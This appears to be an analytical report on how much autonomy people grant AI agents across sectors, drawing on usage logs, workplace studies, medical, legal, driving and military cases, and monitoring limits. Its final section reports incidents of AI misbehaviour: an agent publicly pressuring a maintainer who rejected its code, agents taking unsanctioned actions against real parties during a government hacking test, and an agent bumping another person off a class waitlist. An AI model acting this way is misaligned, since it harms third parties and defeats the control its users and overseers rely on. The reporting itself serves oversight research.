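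Allen doubts that unapproved use explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives already report such high rates of AI use, but accepts that it may be a serious problem for employers. In Britain, 55% of workers told the ONS that they used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it. Larger businesses were much more likely than small ones to be unsure how many of their employees used AI.

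## Usage logs and workplace studies of AI agents

Usage logs from AI companies show more than surveys do about how much people let AI do on its own. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that just over half of conversations in its chat app were collaborative, with the user learning, revising or asking for feedback. Most use by customers who connect their own software to Claude was automated. Agents do most of their work through such connections or in coding tools.

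### A million agent actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers' software. A tool call is a single action an agent takes through a program, such as editing a file or sending a message. Claude read each call in context and judged its field of work, whether a person seemed to be involved and whether anyone could undo the action.

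Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But at that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones.

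The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes counted a person where there was none. An agent that moderates users' messages, for example, reads text from people who aren't supervising it. On the other hand, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, and Anthropic can't see those reviews.

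Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to long jobs. If one coding session takes 60 actions and ten customer service requests take six each, coding supplies half of the actions but only one of the eleven jobs. The study therefore overstates software's share of the jobs people give to agents. It is less misleading about exposure to risk, because any action can go wrong.

All of this data comes from Anthropic's customers using its own model in late 2025 and early 2026. Agents built on other models may behave differently or work in other fields. Some of the recorded actions may not have been real. The riskiest group of calls involved hiding code that steals passwords for other software, and Anthropic thinks many such calls came from security tests.

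### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people and agents divide programming work, using logs of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led Claude to take about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100.

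People who knew the subject well delegated more. An instruction from a novice typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. The expertise could be in a field other than programming, so an accountant who has never written code but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task.

The work also shifted toward systems already in use. Repairing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19% over the seven months, while running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in a running system may affect customers immediately, without the chance for review that a draft program allows. The study covers only sessions in which a person was giving instructions, so it leaves out automated runs, which are a substantial share of use and presumably the least supervised.

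### Deployment overhang

Deployment overhang is Anthropic's term for the gap between how much autonomy a model could handle and how much its users grant it. Nobody can measure this gap directly, so in its autonomy study Anthropic infers it, mainly from the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it stops. Half of turns last less than about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

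The longest turns grew smoothly, although Anthropic released new models during the period. If the models' ability had been the only limit, the length of these turns should have jumped with each release. The steady growth suggests that users were gradually learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, some of which the older models could already have done. Improvements to the product may also have contributed.

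Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These changes are weaker evidence of an overhang, because better models could have caused both.

Comparing these logs with capability tests from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, can't show how large the overhang is. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while the longest Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is the time a human would need, and a fast model might finish a five-hour task in 40 minutes.

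Some of the overhang is also prudence. A model that fails half the time may be impressive in a test, but a user who could lose their only customer database has good reason to supervise it closely. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that models can do more than people ask of them, though these companies all earn more when customers delegate more.

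The overhang matters for oversight because agents can become more autonomous without a new model. A firm can give its agents more freedom by changing a setting, and a regulator who looked only at model releases would miss the change.

### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turn these approvals off completely in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, which suggests that they still pay attention.

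Users who approve every command have little need to interrupt Claude, because they can refuse a bad command before it runs. If they switch approvals off, they have to catch mistakes by stopping Claude while it is working. Anthropic therefore interprets the pattern as a move from checking each step to watching the whole job, and argues that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action.

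This interpretation is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks or because they differed from other users from the start. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the tool had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

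Users also interrupt mostly to get the task done. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. This shows that many users notice when an agent is going off course, but not that they would notice one that appeared to be doing well while pursuing something they hadn't asked for.

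People supervised the harder work less. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That helps when the model is unsure what the user wants, but it protects much less against an alignment failure, because the misaligned model would itself have to alert the user.

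### Inside the AI laboratories

AI laboratories use agents more than any other sector for which there are detailed records. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and found that by August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six times as many hours as the employees did. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account from 华尔街见闻, notes that these ratios exclude agents that run entirely on their own.

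At a ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour, even an employee who did nothing but supervise could spend only ten minutes on each hour of an agent's work. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

Employees can't read everything the agents write, either. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's estimates of how long it would take one person to read a week of their agents' output, at 250 words a minute:

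| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent the whole week reading would get through about 9% of the output. Engineers don't need to read all of it, because much of an agent's output is intermediate work and programs can test code that no person has read. According to the Korean summary, engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code people had written. That is reassuring about ordinary quality, but it doesn't account for faults the engineers missed.

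People supervising agents also have to notice which requests matter most. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares agents to children who call for help with equal urgency whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding from a cut finger. Employees have built tools to sort agents' requests, and they use some agents to review the work of others, although the reviewing agents may miss the same errors. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of employees' Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

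Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these findings. Researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing ahead of an expected stock market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). An hour of agent work also isn't equal to an hour of employee work, so the ratio is better evidence of how much agent activity there is to supervise than of how much useful work the agents did.

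The change appears smaller in Google DeepMind's report from the same month, which found that about 88% of code changes there still needed a human to steer or contribute. The two companies' figures could still describe similar ways of working, since an engineer who gives one instruction to each of six agents has steered all six. The 88% figure also doesn't measure how carefully anyone examined the code changes that involved a human.

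### What Anthropic's customers changed, and what stalled

Few ordinary firms work like this. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that executives think most companies have given workers AI tools without figuring out what to do next. In Anthropic's survey for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of businesses used agents for work with several stages, but only 16% used them for processes that cross teams or run from end to end.

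Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) looks at the reasons through 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviews covered nearly 300 uses of AI, and the most valuable uses often required the company to reorganise. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account, describes how some companies merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester so that one person could take a product from idea to release. A construction company has an agent collect progress reports from its sites each morning. Its project managers, who used to do this by telephone, now spend the time talking to clients about bigger problems.

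Tools that fitted into the existing working day were easier to introduce but usually achieved less. Employees can speed up their own tasks but usually have no authority to redesign the process around them. Factory owners had the same problem when they attached an electric motor to the old shafts.

AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech account, reports the results that interviewees described for their uses of AI. Of these uses, 55% increased output or quality, 19% cut costs, 7% directly benefited employees, and 19% had produced no business value so far. In about a quarter of the uses that had produced no value, checking the AI's work had used up all the time it saved.

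AI Founders also gives the number of times that interviewees mentioned each obstacle:

| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Too much AI output to review | 49 |
| Resistance from staff | 43 |
| Need for expert review and testing | 42 |
| Sceptical customers | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

A better model wouldn't necessarily remove the most common obstacle, and could make it worse by producing more to review. The reviewing often falls to someone other than the person who saved time. Interviewees complained of "Claude grenades". For example, a colleague takes seconds to send the IT department seven pages of AI-written instructions, which someone there then has to decipher.

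One company introduced a tool to help its staff approve documents, hoping to double their speed and cut the next year's hiring by more than 90%. The tool was good enough, but staff had little reason to accept twice the workload. Some finished a review in two minutes while others still took more than ten, and managers considered offering gift cards to speed them up. Nobody reported whether the two-minute reviews caught as many mistakes as the longer ones. If they caught fewer, rewarding speed would make the reviews a weaker safeguard.

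Other tools worked but went largely unused. An equipment maker could easily translate its product into ten languages but gave up because it had no support staff who spoke them. Lawyers at one firm barely used the automated tools that management had built for them. Some companies shelved systems that worked, and a law firm went back to its old process, according to 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report.

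Employees also concealed automation that worked. One executive found that staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. Employers can't supervise automation they don't know about.

All of these companies had bought Claude, so the interviews provide little evidence about firms that decided against AI. This may be why regulation came up only four times, since a hospital whose lawyers had ruled out Claude would not have been interviewed. The counts also measure how often people raised a problem, which may differ from how much delay it caused.

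### Which sectors grant the most autonomy

No study ranks sectors by how much autonomy they give AI, so any ranking has to be pieced together from scattered evidence. In the autonomy study, Claude rated groups of similar agent actions on a scale from 1 (the agent follows explicit instructions) to 10 (it works independently). Sorting customer service requests scored above 6, and a group of cryptocurrency trades scored 7.7, although the trades may have been simulated. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2, and moving reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9.

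A measure Anthropic published in March 2026 supports part of this order. It estimates how much of each occupation's work people do with Claude, giving more weight to automated use. TechInformed reports that programmers ranked first at 75%, followed by customer service representatives, with data entry clerks at 67%. Even in computing and mathematical jobs as a whole, Claude covered only 33% of tasks, though language models could in theory handle 94%.

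The table lists the kinds of work roughly from most to least autonomy. The last column repeats the Census Bureau's figures for the nearest sector.

| Kind of work | Evidence of autonomy | US firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Six agent hours per employee hour | – |
| Software development | Nearly half of tool calls; frequent automatic approval | 40% (information) |
| Customer service and clerical work | High autonomy scores; heavy automated use | Spread across sectors |
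| Finance | Few tool calls, but some very independent agents | 34% |
| Law and other professional services | Drafts that professionals review | 33% |
| Health care | Looking up records on request | 22% |
| Construction and other physical work | Mostly office tasks | Low |

This order is fairly reliable at the top but close to guesswork in the middle. A few independent trading agents don't show that banks give AI much freedom. Law could move up soon, since legal workers are among the fastest-growing groups of Claude Code users outside software.

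Finance and professional services are close behind the information sector in the share of firms that use AI, but much further behind software in what agents do. Health care is above the national average on the first measure but near the bottom on the second. Retail may rank higher on the second measure than on the first. Few American retailers use AI, but those that let an agent answer their customers may give it more freedom than most clinics do.

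## Cases from sectors where errors are costly

People let AI act far less freely in health care than in software. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute such differences mainly to safety. They argue that AI spreads slowly wherever a mistake can do serious harm, and they predict that this will continue. If they are right, the sectors where an alignment failure could kill someone will have the most time to prepare for one.

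### Fifty uses of prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways organisations predict how individuals will behave and then make decisions about them. Courts predict which defendants will reoffend, insurers predict which customers will make claims, and welfare agencies predict which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most of these organisations still use regression, a decades-old technique that adds up a few hand-picked factors, each with its own weight. They rarely use more complex machine learning. Narayanan and Kapoor found none that used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They attribute the lag mainly to safety, because it is harder to foresee how a complex model will behave in every situation.

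Another possible reason is that newer methods add little. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of a contest in which 160 teams used detailed records of several thousand families to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. The best entries did only slightly better than a regression with four factors. An agency that kept its old formula after reading those results might be making a sensible choice on grounds of accuracy alone.

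The list also shows how old the methods are, not how much of the decision people have handed over to them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these applications have proliferated. A judge who relies on a simple formula to set bail can still jail the wrong person, so using old statistical methods does not guarantee caution.

### How the sepsis tool failed

Their other main example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, spread quickly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic released it in 2018 and that hundreds of American hospitals used it. The tool gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on hospital inpatients, which found that the tool caught 33% of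 sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were right. At those rates, if 70 of 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the tool would catch 23 cases, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

In Epic's own tests, some of the tool's correct predictions only reflected what doctors already suspected, because a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics and the order raised the patient's score. Wong and colleagues suggest two further causes. Epic had tested the tool against labels that didn't follow the clinical definition of sepsis, and a model fitted to one group of hospitals may work badly in others.

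Results varied widely between hospitals. A common measure of sepsis prediction tools is the chance that they give a higher score to a patient who will develop sepsis than to one who won't, so a coin toss would get 0.5. Outside tests of Epic's first version gave values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Narayanan and Kapoor blame complexity, which makes errors like the antibiotics one hard to catch. But the first version was a form of regression, from the same family of techniques as most of their 50 applications. Its 2022 replacement, which combines many small decision trees, is more complex and works better. Hospitals also didn't wait for proof. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. Epic sold its tool without authorisation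 from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA first authorised an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis in 2024, and that tool came from another company.

Wong and colleagues tested the replacement on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. When they set it to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of its alerts were right, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. These results somewhat overstate its performance, because the test left out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which the patient met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 in the Emory hospitals in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's settings could miss many cases or get too many alerts. Each buyer has to find its own threshold, which is a form of co-invention.

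More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, three years after Epic replaced it. In this case, slow diffusion delayed the move to a safer tool.

### Medicine: what simulations, regulators and clinics show

A better way to test the safety claim is to look at gates, the checks that a system capable of a dangerous task must pass before anyone may use it for that task.

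Microsoft's diagnostic system has yet to pass one. It works through a case step by step, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. A coordinating program runs a simulated panel of experts, which decides what to ask the patient, orders tests, looks at the results and revises its hypotheses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the system's results in October, but *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had already reported up to 85% accuracy on similar cases in June 2025.

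The doctors in the 2025 comparison got only 20% right, but Microsoft had forbidden them to consult textbooks, search engines or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Doctors in the new study scored 36% when they could consult reference works and 22% when they could not, according to 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On records from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. All the doctors were generalists, although in a hospital specialists or teams would usually handle cases as hard as the first set. Much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, according to Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, so its abilities could keep rising while the hospital trial continues.

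It isn't clear whether that trial has started. 박 reports that researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have begun a study with real patients, while EconoTimes described the study as planned. Either way, at least 16 months after showing strong results in simulation, Microsoft has published no evidence about real patients. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this delay, and most of it seems justified, because a simulation can't show whether patients do better.

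The AI devices already available to American clinicians mostly do narrow jobs, such as finding signs of disease in a scan. The FDA had authorised more than 1,600 of them by September 2026, with more in radiology than in any other field (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Most came through the 510(k) route, which is quicker because the maker only has to show that the device is similar enough to one already on sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of all 1,357 devices authorised up to December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and three had evidence on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

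FDA review of narrow devices therefore takes time but doesn't require much evidence of benefit. Passing review also doesn't lead to wide use. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched American insurance claims up to mid-2023 and found only two kinds of AI device with more than 10,000 claims, one for heart disease and one for eye damage from diabetes. Claims undercount use because hospitals can't bill separately for many AI tools, but they suggest that clinics made little use of many of the devices the FDA had authorized.

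The FDA is still working out how to regulate generative AI medical devices. In August, it published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the devices' risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). By November it had received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the devices' safety, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The agency may let devices reach patients before it settles these questions. A blog post, Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), describes a federal scheme that lets medical AI reach patients first, with proof of safety to come later.

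### Driving: twenty-five years for the last few miles

In 1995 a minivan built at Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a journey from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Researchers worked the pedals and steered for the remaining 50 miles or so. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened a driverless service to the public in part of greater Phoenix in October 2020.

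The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares the development of driverless cars with that of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself and within a few hours was better than any person. Developers of driverless cars used a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving the software. But each round could be only somewhat bigger than the last, because a failed experiment might kill someone, and the process took more than two decades.

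Proof was also slow because road deaths are rare. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each one. By the rule of three from the drug-dose example, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no more deadly than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published this calculation in 2016. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 127 million miles by September 2025. The company could show a benefit sooner for more common harms, and its own analysis found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

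By February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The deployment is successful but still accounts for a tiny share of driving. If an average ride is five miles, Waymo's cars cover about 100 million miles a year, or 0.003% of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive.

Driverless cars also needed state permits, which officials could revoke. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Yet for a decade carmakers have sold systems that steer, brake and change lanes on motorways without any such permit, because a person in the driver's seat remains responsible. Both kinds of system can kill at the same speed on the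 same road, but regulators require strict approval only for those that remove the driver.

### Law: use before adequate performance

Lawyers began relying on AI for court filings before it could do the work. On 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported its bar exam score, a lawyer in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The colleague who researched the brief had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT had said it was. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

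Formal adoption was slower. In surveys by the American Bar Association, the share of lawyers who reported using AI tools rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. The tools firms could buy were better than ChatGPT but still unreliable. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested AI research products from the main legal publishers and found that they gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.

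Meanwhile, the number of invented citations kept growing. The researcher Damien Charlotin, who collects court decisions about AI-invented material, had found more than 500 by November 2025. Many involved people representing themselves, who have no firm to set rules for them. The count includes only cases in which a judge noticed the invented material and wrote about it, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble, so we can't calculate an error rate from it. Nearly all of these cases appear to involve plain AI errors that a person failed to check for.

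Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the most important legal work, such as preparing filings, is the hardest to evaluate because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. This is true of arguments, but anyone with a legal database can check in a minute whether a case exists. That didn't protect the courts from false citations, because nothing forced anyone to check. A lawyer has to sign a filing and can be punished if it is false, but only after the judge and the other side have spent time on it. An overworked lawyer who skips the check faces no penalty unless someone notices.

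### Defence: rivalry against caution

Armed forces have strong reasons to be careful with AI, since a mistake can kill civilians or their own soldiers. Unlike hospitals, they also have a reason to move fast, because an enemy may adopt AI first. In the adoption rule used earlier, rivalry raises the value of a system (V), and much of the loss from errors (L) falls on people who have no say in the decision.

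In the war in Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio link between small attack drones and their pilots, often in the last few hundred metres. Software that locks onto a target and steers the drone the rest of the way removes the need for the link. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that such software raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukrainian units were using it by 2024, about two years after the full-scale invasion. They did not need to wait until it was nearly perfect, because it already failed much less often than pilots did without it.

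Rivalry can also weaken an existing review requirement. American policy requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, but it lets the deputy secretary of defence waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, explicitly to offset China's advantage in numbers. It reportedly delivered hundreds by the deadline, so buying and integrating equipment took longer than planned despite the rivalry.

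Human review doesn't always slow decisions down much. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army knew that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong, and reviewers often spent around 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed this account and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, reviewers often approved strikes without really checking the identifications.

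The same governments are far more cautious about using AI in nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rivalry is at least as intense in this area, but a false alarm could start a war that destroys both sides, so each gains from the other's caution.

### The four cases compared

The table gives the key dates for one task from each sector. Dates marked "est." are rough because people disagree about how good the performance had to be.

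| Task | Adequate performance | Real use | Gate | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult cases | June 2025, in simulation | None outside research | Hospital trials, then the FDA | Boston study planned or just begun |
| Driving with nobody at the wheel | 2017–2020 (est.) | October 2020 | Company testing and state permits | Over 400,000 rides a week (February 2026) |
| Researching and drafting court filings | Still disputed | By March 2023 | None before filing; fines afterwards | Over 500 decisions on invented material (November 2025) |
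| Steering a drone to its target | 2024 (est.) | By 2024 | Military review, which officials can waive | Regular use in Ukraine |

Safety concerns slowed adoption in the first two tasks, where someone could block it in advance. They did little to slow it in the other two, although a false citation can make someone lose a case and a misguided drone can kill the wrong person. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and I didn't choose them at random. Each is famous because some aspect of its adoption was unusually slow or fast.

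### Why clinics report more AI use than their staff do

Across health care as a whole, businesses report using AI slightly more than American businesses in general. This looks like an even bigger problem for the safety claim, since health care should be well behind if stakes decided how fast a sector adopts AI. According to Kent Applied, the lead shrank from an average of 2.9 percentage points around the end of 2025 to 1.8 points in the third quarter of 2026.

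Health care workers report using AI at work less than other workers do. In a March 2026 Census Bureau survey, about one in three had used it in the previous week, compared with 41% of workers in other occupations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026). Adjusted for differences such as age, education and income, the gap was 12 percentage points. Only about one in ten people responded to the survey, so small differences in the results mean little.

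Both results can be right, partly because one survey counts businesses and the other counts people. Many health care workers also spend the day on their feet with patients, when a chatbot is of little use.

AI adoption also depends on the kind of work. The Census Bureau's older, narrower question covered only the use of AI in producing goods or services, which for a clinic mostly means care. By that measure, about 8.3% of health care businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 23.2% in information services and 11.6% in finance and insurance, according to TechTarget. Health care moved above the national rate only when the question covered every business function, as we would expect if clinics adopt AI for paperwork before treatment. A 2024 American Medical Association survey of American doctors found the same pattern, with about 21% using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes and 12% using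 it to help with diagnosis.

"Paperwork first" is a fair description of the order within health care, but in the workers' survey the sector was behind others on paperwork too. Only 17.4% of health care workers used AI for administrative tasks, compared with 29.9% of other workers. They were ahead only in using it for "medical care", by 11 points after adjustment, but the questionnaire didn't define the term, and some people may have meant questions about their own health.

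Some clinicians also use AI outside authorised products. In 2024 Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 general practitioners in Britain and found that 20% had used generative AI tools such as ChatGPT in their practice. Of those, 29% had used them to write up appointments and 28% to suggest possible diagnoses. About one in 18 of the doctors surveyed had therefore used a general tool for diagnostic suggestions, two years before the FDA asked the public how to regulate such devices. This makes authorisations a poor guide to when AI began to influence treatment, though such hidden use can't explain why health care workers report less AI use than others.

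### High-stakes tasks without a gate

A regulator usually decides whether software is a medical device by looking at what its maker says it is for. A program sold to diagnose disease needs authorisation. But a doctor can also get a diagnosis by typing symptoms into a general assistant that no regulator has tested for that purpose. Whether a product needs authorisation therefore depends much more on the task and the seller's description than on the sector. This explains how one hospital can have a strictly controlled scanner, an untested sepsis alert and a junior doctor using a chatbot on a phone.

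Several tasks with serious consequences had no effective check in advance in the cases above:

- a doctor or patient asking a general chatbot for a diagnosis or a dose
- a lawyer, or a person without one, submitting AI research to a court
- a driver relying on a system that steers but leaves the driver responsible
- an officer approving a target that software has suggested, with seconds to decide

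In each of these cases, a person is formally in charge, so no regulator tests the system for the task first. This works only if that person has the time, knowledge and motive to disagree with the AI. The same is true of coding agents that change software for hospitals or power companies when the customer's only protection is the developer's review.

Regulators sometimes add safeguards after a disaster. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that societies can regulate dangerous uses as they arise. But traders had adopted the systems long before the crash, and the harm was mostly financial losses that investors could recover. A doctor's misplaced trust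 in a chatbot would be harder to spot, because it produces no visible signal like a sudden fall in prices and the patient's record may not mention AI.

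## Incident records: where AI systems have misbehaved first

Most public reports of AI systems acting against their users' intentions come from software developers, who give agents far more work than other people do and are better placed to notice when something goes wrong. The reports therefore don't show that AI misbehaves more often in software than elsewhere, or that it does the most harm there.

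### Counting incidents on X

The largest public count of incidents comes from social media. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts sharing screenshots of AI systems' behaviour or links to conversations with them. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction, so an incident in their data need not involve deception.

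The search found 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post, including its images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A post scored 1 if it showed an ordinary error, and 3 if there was some evidence but a mistake was at least as likely an explanation. A score of 5 required a clear transcript or screenshot of behaviour that was hard to explain as a mistake. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more and merged those about the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

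The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the five months, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Growing public interest in misbehaving AI therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But companies released many new agents during those months, so part of the increase may reflect more people using them.

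The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British research organisation where the three work, has since turned the project into a continuous count called the Loss of Control Observatory. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the Observatory's figures for the summer. The table adds them to those from the original study.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
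| 12 October–12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February–12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

News reports in August correctly described a record rate of reported incidents after a near-doubling in a month. But the rate had fallen by about half after its previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. July's rate only matched the one in late winter, and the August record was about 8% above the March peak. It seems unlikely that AI models misbehaved half as often by June and then returned to their earlier rate. People's willingness to post about incidents probably changed too, and it may have risen in late July, when an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was widely reported.

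Software developers using AI at work posted most of the 2026 cases, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). This describes who reported the incidents, not necessarily what kind of work the AI was doing. In one case outside software, an Australian's personal agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular morning class to give its user the place. The agent later apologised but couldn't put the other person back.

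### Three incidents

Only one incident in the original study scored 8, and none scored 9. It involved matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that programmers download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a change to the library's code, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which included nothing of the kind. The post damaged one person's reputation, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues also worried that an agent had tried to pressure someone into giving up control over software that so many people rely on.

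The second incident happened during a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that, in the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The project's developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

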